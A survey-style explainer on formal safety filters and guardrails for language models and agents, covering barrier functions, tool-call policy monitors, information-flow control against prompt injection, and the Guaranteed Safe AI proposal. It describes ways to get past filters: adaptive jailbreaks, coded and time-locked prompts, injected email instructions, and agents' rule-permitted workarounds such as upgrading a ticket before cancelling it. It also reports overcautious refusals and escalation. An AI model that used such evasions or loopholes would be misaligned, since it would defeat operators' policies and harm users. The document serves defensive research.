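| Model | Nine attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28 → 32 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20 → 21 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
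| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 42 → 43 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 28 → 29 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The drop in the first column is large for every model. The barrier calculation seems to account for some of it, because a simpler version did worse. When Tran and colleagues used the classifier only to decide when to intervene on Gemma, and then applied one of two fixed corrections, the nine attacks still succeeded 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the correction. However, the classifier that judged the answers had also labelled the training data, so a harmful answer that it mistakes for a safe one counts as safe in both places.

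Tran and colleagues say that ordinary performance was preserved, which is accurate for three of the models, but Qwen2's mathematics score fell by almost half. The score was just as low at a tenth of the correction strength, and SaP caused a similar drop, so an overly strong correction does not seem to be the reason.

The choice of α matters more than the table suggests. Tran and colleagues state that the table's results use α = 0.01, but their own comparison of strengths lists the figures for every model except Qwen2 under α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time against Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence, and 61% against Ministral. Stronger settings made some models less useful. Qwen2 refused 60% of harmless requests at α = 0.1, and at 0.2 Ministral refused 68% of them and its mathematics score fell to 10%. An operator would therefore have to tune α separately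 for each model.

### A proved margin for an idealised transformer

Neither filter's proof describes how a transformer computes. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) include that computation in the dynamics by treating the model's layers as a continuous flow, with depth as time and each token's vector as a moving point. Their filter changes only the first token's vector, while a toxicity classifier scores the last token's vector. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), the main result is that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights.

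The control is indirect. Moving the first token's vector changes how attention moves the last token's vector, and that movement changes the toxicity score over time. Similarly, a car's brakes affect distance by changing speed.

Silvestre and colleagues' filter keeps toxicity below a threshold γ but allows it to come arbitrarily close. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a guaranteed margin ε. They set h = γ − toxicity and use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without limit as the state approaches the margin:

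V = ln(h/(h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, V rises from 0.4 at h = 0.3 to 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. Whenever h is below a chosen comfortable level, the filter makes the smallest change to the first token that brings V back towards its value at that level. Under the theorem, h never falls below its starting value or the comfortable level, whichever is smaller. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the comfortable level of h is 0.3, a text that starts with a toxicity of 0.3 has a starting h of 0.2, so its toxicity never rises above 0.3.

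The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The toxicity classifier is smooth. Many classifiers contain ReLUs and are not, so the filter would need a smooth replacement.
- Within some region of states, changing the first token's vector can push the last one in any direction. At any single state this is true for almost all weights, but someone has to check it across the whole region for a particular model.
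- The classifier's score has a slope everywhere in the region. It has none at its highest and lowest points, so the region must exclude even the least toxic state.
- At the start, h is above the margin and not falling too fast.
- The correction can be as large as necessary, and the filter updates it continuously.

The guarantee also ends if the path leaves the region, and the theorem does not ensure that the path stays inside. The car's controller, by contrast, never leaves the set in which its proof applies.

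Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Each token is a point on a circle, and toxicity depends on the angle between the second token and a fixed safe direction. They compared their filter with the earlier one in 150 runs, and h never fell below zero with either filter. The median of the lowest h in each run was 0.34 with their filter and 0.08 with the earlier one. In 1.3% of runs, however, h fell below the margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the computer updates the correction at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. Their filter's average correction was about 56 times as large as the earlier filter's. When they added an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1 to the correction, h fell below zero in 18% of runs with their filter and 55% with the earlier one.

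The model leaves out discrete layers, rounding, the rule that a token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the random sampling of tokens. It treats depth as time, so the path in the theorem is one pass through the network rather than the generation of a text. Singh and colleagues write that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

### What transfers from the car

The four things that a safety proof needs take a different form in each filter.

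| | CBF-LLM | BarrierSteer | Barrier-Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | One hidden state at one layer | The vectors of all tokens at a given depth |
| Dynamics | Append a token | The state moves exactly as the program commands | Continuous version of a transformer |
| Unsafe set | Negative score from a sentiment classifier | Negative score from classifiers trained on labelled answers | Toxicity score above a threshold |
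| What the certificate shows | The score stays at zero or more if some token always passes | Each correction reduces the violation, in a one-step model | The score keeps its margin while the path stays in the region |

The text so far, together with the model's weights, determines the probability of every possible next token, so in that respect it is a complete state. A single hidden state is not complete, because the next hidden state also depends, through attention, on the vectors of all earlier tokens.

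BarrierSteer's dynamics hide this problem. The car's h accounts for the limits of the brakes, but Tran and colleagues assume that the hidden state moves exactly as the program commands, in any direction and by any amount. Under that assumption, some movement always satisfies the barrier condition as long as the gradient is not zero. The argument doesn't use the language model's weights, so the theorem would also hold for a model that writes nonsense. The next token can take the hidden state somewhere unexpected, and the program has to correct it again. A more realistic approach would model how the network moves the state. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) does this with a linear approximation and reports less toxic text in tests, but does not guarantee it.

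Because the program can move the state so freely, staying in the safe set is easy, and whether the text is safe depends almost entirely on the classifier that defines the set. The robot filter AEGIS similarly depended on the ellipsoid it drew around an obstacle, but someone can measure whether a milk carton sticks out of its ellipsoid. There is no comparable way to measure whether a hidden state with a positive score will lead to a harmful sentence, so the classifier can only be checked against other judgements of the text.

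Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee, which would need a classifier whose safe set matched harmless text for every possible prompt and answer. The classifier is trained on finite data, and even a truly safe state at layer 20 passes through later layers and random token sampling before it becomes text.

### Why harm is not a property of the text alone

A better classifier would solve only part of the problem. A list of the hours when a warehouse has no guard is useful to both its manager and a burglar. If both ask for it in the same words, the model computes the same hidden states, so no classifier that reads only those states can distinguish the two cases. The hidden states omit the requester's intent, just as the car's state omits the wet road.

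*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on filters that judge what a text means rather than which words it contains, because what a text conveys depends on which codes its reader knows. The proof assumes that the model can reliably rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies. Given one text that the filter accepts and one that it rejects, the user and the model could agree on a code that swaps them, and the user could then recover the rejected text from the accepted one. A filter without information about the user's codes would therefore have to reject the accepted text as well. The same argument applies to every other text, so such a filter must either accept everything or reject everything.

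Texts that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Glukhov and colleagues point out that each function in a malicious program may have an ordinary use, and a user could request the functions in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. A barrier function evaluated on only one conversation would never return a negative score. Even a filter that classified every individual answer correctly would miss the harm, because the state includes only one of the texts whose combination is unsafe.

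When the text is itself a program, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted class. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters with limited computing time. Their first result uses *time-lock puzzles*, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message in a puzzle that is quick to create but takes a long, predictable time to solve. They prove that some language models would solve such a puzzle and obey the request inside it, while a much faster filter could not distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. A filter with as much computing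 time as the model could solve the puzzle, but it would be expensive to run, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

Ball and colleagues' second result concerns filters that check answers. For every language model, there is another of similar speed and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They illustrate the difficulty with a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Whether the plan is harmful depends on what happens when a company carries it out.

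Both results depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. They also show only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that their constructed models may behave in contrived ways. The results therefore don't show that a filter will fail on any particular model in use today. They apply most directly to CBF-LLM, whose classifier takes only the text as input. BarrierSteer's classifier uses the model's internal computation, where the solution to a puzzle or the meaning of a coded answer might be visible. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, but this does not prove that a classifier inside it would succeed.

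A rule avoids part of this difficulty if it concerns an outcome that a program can observe, such as whether a file still exists. But programs do not observe most of the harm that text can do.

### The case for a conditional guarantee

Supporters of these filters reply that a guarantee with conditions is still useful, partly because engineers can change a filter without retraining the language model. Miyaoka and Inoue describe a company that discovers an ethical problem in the data behind its safety training. Removing that data's influence from a trained model is difficult, but the company could switch off a separate filter and repair it while the service continued. It could also add a second filter, such as one that keeps text simple enough for children, without changing the first.

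Tran and colleagues tested this modularity on Qwen2. They trained a separate classifier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud, violence and disclosure of private information, and combined them with the formula for h. On 1,120 new prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% without a filter to an average of 4.7% with a single classifier and 0.9% with all 14 combined.

The theorem explains less of this success than it appears to. For this test, Tran and colleagues lowered κ from 100 to 0.01. If all 14 classifiers give a state the same score s, the combined score is then s − 264, so a state that every classifier accepts can still lie far outside the combined safe set. When BarrierSteer intervenes, it therefore corrects the state much more strongly than the individual scores would require. Harmful answers did fall, but this is evidence for the effect of a strong correction rather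 than evidence that the system stays inside the set its classifiers define.

The other argument for conditional guarantees is that people can measure how well the condition holds. Tran and colleagues point to recent work on hidden-state classifiers that are good enough for commercial services, and argue that an approximate safe set learned from data can be useful in practice. An operator can test such a classifier on new examples, add a barrier when a new kind of harm appears, and adjust α while the model is in use. However, these measurements only cover the prompts tested. In tests on Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped all nine familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs.

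Glukhov and colleagues similarly conclude from their impossibility results that a filter should serve as one layer of protection among several. Computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, and it limits the damage with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

Singh and colleagues show how a proof could take a classifier's known error into account. If the smooth classifier in the filter never differs from the original by more than η, and the filter keeps a margin ε larger than η, then the original classifier's score also stays below the threshold by at least ε − η. Engineers can try to bound the difference between two classifiers, but nobody knows how to bound the difference between a classifier's score and the harm that a text will do.

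## Language-model agents: defining safety by outcomes and permitted actions

More of the harm a language model causes can be observed when it acts instead of only writing. A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to *tools*, which are functions such as "cancel this reservation" or "send this email". The model writes a tool's name and inputs, and a program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text. This repeats until the task is finished.

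Language-model agents share some of the features that made the car's proof possible. A program can read a bank balance after every purchase, so "the balance must never fall below next month's rent" is as exact as x ≥ 0. Tool calls also have a fixed form, so a program can check each one against a rule before running it, without judging what a paragraph means. Some researchers therefore define safety by the outcomes an agent must avoid, and others by the tool calls it may make.

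### How close the agent will come to failure

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define safety by outcomes in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They argue that most guardrails, the filters companies put around language models, check the text of an answer, but the harm may come several steps later.

In this method, the engineer chooses a *failure margin*, a number that measures the distance from failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping assistant, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The unsafe set contains the states with a negative margin, regardless of the words the agent used to reach them.

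A positive margin is not enough, as the car two feet from the wall showed. Pandya and colleagues therefore use the *safety value*,

V(state) = max over policies of (min over time of the margin),

where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. V is the smallest margin the agent would ever reach if it did its best to avoid failure from now on. For the car approaching the wall, V is the same as the barrier function h, the gap left after full braking. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set.

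Each action also has a value, which is the smallest margin that occurs if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a cart holds items costing $60, $30 and $10, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove one more item before checkout. Removing the $60 item leaves a total of $40, so that action has a value of $10. Removing the $30 item leaves $70, so its value is −$20. The *monitor* allows an action if its value is positive. Otherwise, the *fallback policy* replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

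Nobody can compute these values exactly for an agent that reads web pages, so Pandya and colleagues train a language model to estimate them. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It learns by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error in a simulator. The model reads a text description of the situation and tries an action, and the simulator returns the new margin. Training then moves the model's estimate Q for that action towards

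(1 − γ) × new margin + γ × min(new margin, best Q from the new state),

with γ = 0.99. If γ were 1, this would say that an action is worth the smaller of the margin right after it and the best value still available. The standard learning methods need γ below 1 to settle on an answer.

The same network serves as monitor and fallback. It doesn't need access to the agent's parameters, so one guardrail can protect several different agents.

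### Three simulated tests

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model chooses at each step whether to steer left, right or straight. Pandya and colleagues chose this problem because they could compare the results with a nearly ideal answer, not to suggest that language models should drive cars. Each model in the table steered on its own.

| Model that steers | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
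|---|---|---|
| Small network given the exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The model in the third row is the same size as ReGuard, so the difference in their results comes from training. The third-row model was trained on a second language model's judgements of whether each action was safe, and those judgements were poor. Training on the nearly ideal answers instead raised success to 81.9%. The last three rows show general models that were not trained for this task. GPT-5 was also run with reduced reasoning, so its score is weak evidence of what a current model could do with more reasoning.

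ReGuard was then used to filter the actions of three Llama agents of increasing size, and it gave the highest success rate for each. For the main alternative, Pandya and colleagues retrained LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and ended the simulation when it detected danger. This gave the lowest failure rate, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without a filter, and a real car could not avoid a crash this way. Adding a recovery policy barely helped because the classifier predicted only one step ahead and often detected danger too late for the car to steer away.

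In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to bring the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Three smaller Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the models.

In the third test, the model advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, instead of steering. One version of the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite. ReGuard received the correct steering choice, so its task was to phrase the advice persuasively. When it gave advice only at steps its monitor flagged as dangerous, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with the ordinary driver and from 67.8% to 57.1% with the driver that needed urgency. The monitor flagged 62% and 72% of all steps, respectively.

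### Why the learned value is only an estimate

Pandya and colleagues state that they provide no formal guarantee. The exact V would be a certificate, because from every state with V ≥ 0 some action leads to another such state. ReGuard estimates V with a network trained on a finite number of simulated situations, and the estimate is not guaranteed to have this property elsewhere.

ReGuard's monitor also tends to err in the dangerous direction, by overestimating the system's ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback failed to prevent an accident.

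The training formula can add to this optimism when the only aim is to avoid failure. Suppose a car is 50 m from the wall after an action, but even with the best braking it will end up 0.2 m too far. The true value is −0.2 m. The formula gives 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 0.2, or about +0.3 m, so a perfectly trained monitor would let the action pass. A γ closer to 1 shrinks this error. (The driving tests used a variant that also counts reaching the goal.)

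Pandya and colleagues suggest checking a trained guardrail with conformal prediction, one of the statistical methods that Lin and Bansal used for vehicles. An engineer could make the guardrail stricter until few of the sampled starting states it classified as safe led to failure. The resulting bound would have the same limits as Lin and Bansal's and would apply only to the simulator.

A proof would have to bound the outputs of a billion-parameter network for every possible description, over the whole run. In the driving test, the true state is three numbers, two for position and one for heading, but ReGuard receives it as 370 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A grid method could compute the safe set directly over those three variables and ignore the text, but the state of a shopping site can't be reduced to a few numbers.

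The other obstacle is that Pandya and colleagues' method needs a simulator that produces reliable outcomes, which they say remains an open problem for many kinds of agent. A program can easily add up the prices in a shopping cart, but a simulator used to train a guardrail for an agent that negotiates by email would have to predict how people reply.

### When refusing is not safe

Every filter in the earlier sections needed a safe fallback action. The car could brake, and the F-16 could turn around. A safe fallback is easier to find for text than for driving, because a chatbot can refuse at any point in a conversation and a refusal usually leaves the world unchanged.

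According to the LessWrong post *refusals that could become catastrophic*, the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models says that "the null action of refusal" is always compatible with the model's hard constraints, its few absolute prohibitions. If the constraints only forbid actions, a model that does nothing breaks none of them. The post objects that in extreme situations a refusal may not be safe, and might even conflict with the constraint against undermining human oversight.

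An agent can cause harm by refusing to act or by stopping partway through a task. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer as its car approaches an obstacle at speed. Milder cases occur in ordinary office software. Suppose a customer asks to move to an earlier flight, and the agent cancels the old booking before buying the new one. If a filter blocks the purchase, the customer has no seat, even though the filter has prevented every forbidden action. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through replacing a database may leave neither the old version nor the new one working.

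Stopping is therefore safe only in some states, and a filter that relies on stopping has to keep the agent in those states. Engineers can often arrange this by choosing the order of steps, for example by reserving the new seat before giving up the old one. Where they cannot, the agent needs a recovery policy like ReGuard's or a person ready to take over. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also tell users when it is not helping, even if it does not say why, so they at least know that the job is unfinished.

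### Proving that tool calls follow a policy

Many businesses already have written rules for their staff, often about which actions are allowed. An airline may allow a cancellation only if the passenger has not flown any part of the trip. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns such policies into formulas about the record of an agent's tool calls. For the airline rule, the formula requires every call that cancels a reservation to come after a call that checked the same reservation and found that no flight had been flown.

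Soteria's runtime monitor keeps a record of the agent's tool calls. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the record and checks the formulas that express the rules. If any formula fails, the tool doesn't run. In control terms, the record is the state, each step adds one entry, and the unsafe set contains the records that break a rule. An empty record breaks no prohibition, and a blocked call leaves the record unchanged, so the set of permitted records is forward invariant. The proof requires no assumptions about the language model. It also doesn't need CBF-LLM's assumption that an acceptable next token always exists, because making no call is always an option.

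Blocking cannot enforce every rule. If a policy requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, a monitor cannot make the agent do so. Soteria therefore also requires a plan. Before the agent acts, the language model writes a flowchart of tool calls and conditions, and the program verifier Dafny tries to prove three properties of it:

- every call satisfies the tool's requirements on its inputs
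- the plan never reaches a step where no branch applies
- every path through the plan satisfies every formula

If the proof fails, the model gets the error message and up to eight more attempts. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed. The result holds if the tools behave as described and the agent follows the plan. If the agent departs from the plan, the monitor still blocks forbidden calls, and the plan shows a permitted way to continue.

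He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and found no violations. This result is largely true by construction, because they counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The effect on task completion is more informative, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 follow.

| Tasks | Completed without a filter | Completed without a filter or a violation | Completed with Soteria |
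|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The agent completed more of the customer-service tasks with Soteria than without it. Without a plan, Opus was often too cautious. In retail, it made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a human. On the third group, the agent completed over a third fewer tasks with Soteria, though it had broken a rule in most of the tasks it completed without it. Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

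Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors is less certain. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and fewer planning attempts. Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and the monitor AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none.

The formulas are a weak point. A language model drafts them and people check them, which took a few hours for each group of tasks, but He et al. still found wrong and missing formulas when they audited their results. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), the compiler had to repair or reject 37% of the rules that a language model extracted from an airline policy and 13% of those from a retail policy. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" had become a rule that blocked every tool until the user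 was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication.

### Limiting what untrusted text can change

An agent that reads email or web pages is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. A message might tell the agent to ignore its user and forward the newest email to a stranger. Filters that try to recognise such messages sometimes miss one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that instead tracks where each piece of data came from.

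FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Anything the language model writes after reading untrusted text counts as untrusted too. A typical policy allows a consequential action, such as sending a message, only if trusted data alone led to it.

This would rule out most useful work for an ordinary agent, because one web page would taint the rest of the conversation. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the model. Suppose the user asks the agent to send their three latest emails to a colleague. The email tool stores the messages in a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name. The model then calls the messaging tool with the colleague's address and the variable's name, and a program fills in the contents. Because the model never sees the emails, instructions inside them can't change the recipient.

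If the task requires understanding the emails, a second language model with no tools reads them. FIDES stores its answer in another variable and can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because an attacker can influence only which allowed answer the model gives.

For secret data, Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*. If two databases contain the same public data but different secrets, and any sequence of tool calls the agent might make is run on both, their public data must still match afterwards, which means no secret has been copied into a public place.

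The property does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent sends "Please call me" only when a confidential test result is positive, the message contains no secret, but its arrival reveals the result. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would prevent this leak, but rejected it because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret.

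With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. With the policy checks switched off, hiding the data reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with an ordinary agent. With the checks on for both, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. FIDES aborts when a call violates the policy, which can leave the task half-finished.

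### Harm that follows the rules

Soteria's airline policy allows a cancellation if the ticket is in business class, among other grounds. In one test without a filter, an agent upgraded a customer's reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He et al. describe this as a prohibited workaround, but their formula would accept it because it requires only that some earlier lookup showed a business-class ticket, and a lookup after the upgrade would show one. If the agent also checked that no flight had been flown, both cancellation formulas would hold, and the airline would lose a fare that the rule was meant to protect.

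The bank rule that Yu and colleagues compiled has a similar gap. It allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the account's history. No money reached the attacker in 288 attempted attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, whereas 46.5% of attacks succeeded without the rule. But in eight cases the agent responded to the injected instruction by paying a familiar recipient instead, which the rule permitted even though the user had not asked for the payment. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% when the rule was applied.

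FIDES can allow a different kind of harm, in which an agent passes false information to a trusted recipient. A policy for messages may require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted contents, since otherwise the agent could not forward or summarise emails from untrusted sources. If a contractor falsely reports by email that a bridge inspection is complete, the agent can repeat the report in a summary to the right manager without violating the policy.

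Defining safety by outcomes would treat every way of causing the same loss alike. A failure margin based on the airline's revenue would fall whether the agent cancelled directly or upgraded first. But the monitor would then have to predict the loss before it happened, which ReGuard could only estimate. Rules about actions are easy to check because they refer only to recorded calls, but an agent can look for a permitted sequence that leads to the forbidden result.

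Some agents find such sequences without any attacker. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of tests in which the model had to enforce an airline's ban on changing basic economy flights. The model noticed that passengers could change their cabin class and that tickets in other classes allowed flight changes, so it offered to change the cabin and then the flight. Anthropic attributed this to empathy for customers in difficulty. The behaviour disappeared when the policy included a statement that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. A formula needs a more specific fix, such as requiring that the ticket was already in business class when the agent first looked it up, before it changed anything.

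## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the British programme built on it

Soteria can prove that an airline agent's plan obeys the rules because the rules mention only recorded tool calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes more ambitious proofs about how an advanced AI system will affect the world outside its records. The seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop both Reluplex and CLIPPER. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

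They consider testing too weak for this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also reveal little about a system that can tell when it is being tested. They cite bridges as a historical comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

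### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee resting on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

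The car approaching the wall has all three: its equations of motion, the rule that x never falls below 0, and the algebra about h. The framework keeps this structure but allows for much more uncertainty.

The world model assigns a probability to an event if engineers know how likely it is. If they don't, as with most human behaviour, the model can instead list everything a person might do, and the proof must cover all of it. RSS treats other drivers this way, assuming that the car in front may brake at any rate up to a limit.

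When the model includes probabilities, the guarantee is a limit on the chance of harm. One such certificate is a *supermartingale*, a function V whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Suppose V is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the system starts where V = 0.01, the chance that it ever enters an unsafe state is at most 1%, since a higher chance would raise the average of V above its starting value. The barrier function serves the same purpose for a system without randomness.

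Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one is not equivalent to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
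| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
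| 5 | None needed, because the rule covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
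| 9 | – | – | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" regards only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people need to understand only the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long.

By these definitions, the car's filter has a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier, and the α,β-CROWN proofs for drones reach verifier level 9. The robot filter AEGIS has a level 4 specification, because its formula relies on networks to find the obstacle. World models are harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put the hand-written models that engineers use for aircraft and cars at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Level 3 fits such models better, because nobody derived the car's braking limit from the laws of physics,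 and the limit is wrong on a wet road.

During operation, the AI system's outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. A monitor then compares incoming measurements with the world model's predictions. If they disagree, the proof may no longer apply, so a simpler trusted system takes over and brings the machine to a safe state. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the monitor checks for errors in the world model as well as approaching danger. Developers can also limit each approval to a fixed period, so the verifier has less to prove.

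### Can anyone model enough of the world?

The proposed applications range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, and critics doubt that the method can work for the most ambitious ones. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world in the detail such proofs require, or obtain the data about its initial state that the model would need.

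Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one application, an AI system that would screen orders for synthetic DNA and approve a sequence only if its risk of harmful use stayed below a limit. The world model would have to predict from a molecule's structure whether it can cause disease. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. Researchers would have to infer those facts from data and allow for error. The guarantee would then be only as strong as that statistical estimate, as with the disturbance limits for robots.

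Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the paper, objects that the framework moves the problem into the world model. Suppose an AI system recommends a change to a country's pension rules. Proving that the change will harm nobody requires a model of how employers, savers and markets will react. Building that model and establishing that it can be trusted would be most of the work of judging the recommendation.

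Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000, or about 17 minutes for a system that acts once a second. The formula is sound, but somebody has to establish ε, which is Dickson's problem again.

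They also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But this doesn't show that such a model could support a safety proof, which has to limit the consequences of everything the system might do, whereas a dangerous system needs only one plan that works. The system's own model could also be unreadable, and they accept that a model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate or less clear.

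The most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. RSS supports this, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote down their braking limits, which let Koopman and colleagues work out what happens to the safe gap on ice. But writing an assumption down does not make it true, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to any system whose effects nobody can yet predict.

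Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, two of the paper's authors, favour a route that avoids much of this. In a 2023 proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues summarise, they would start with simple devices such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove that each meets its specification or reveals tampering. They would then combine these devices into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Early products could include computer chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

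These rules concern machines that people designed, so the world model can be small. A proof that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list needs a model of the synthesiser but not of the human body. Biologists still have to determine whether the list contains every dangerous sequence. Omohundro and Tegmark's answer works well for devices because it leaves the hardest part of Dickson's objection outside the theorem.

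### ARIA's gatekeeper

In 2024, Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on this idea at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It aimed for guarantees as strong as those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

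Under the plan, mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs, and the software to store and check them. A new non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would then apply the gatekeeper to problems such as balancing an energy network or designing clinical trials.

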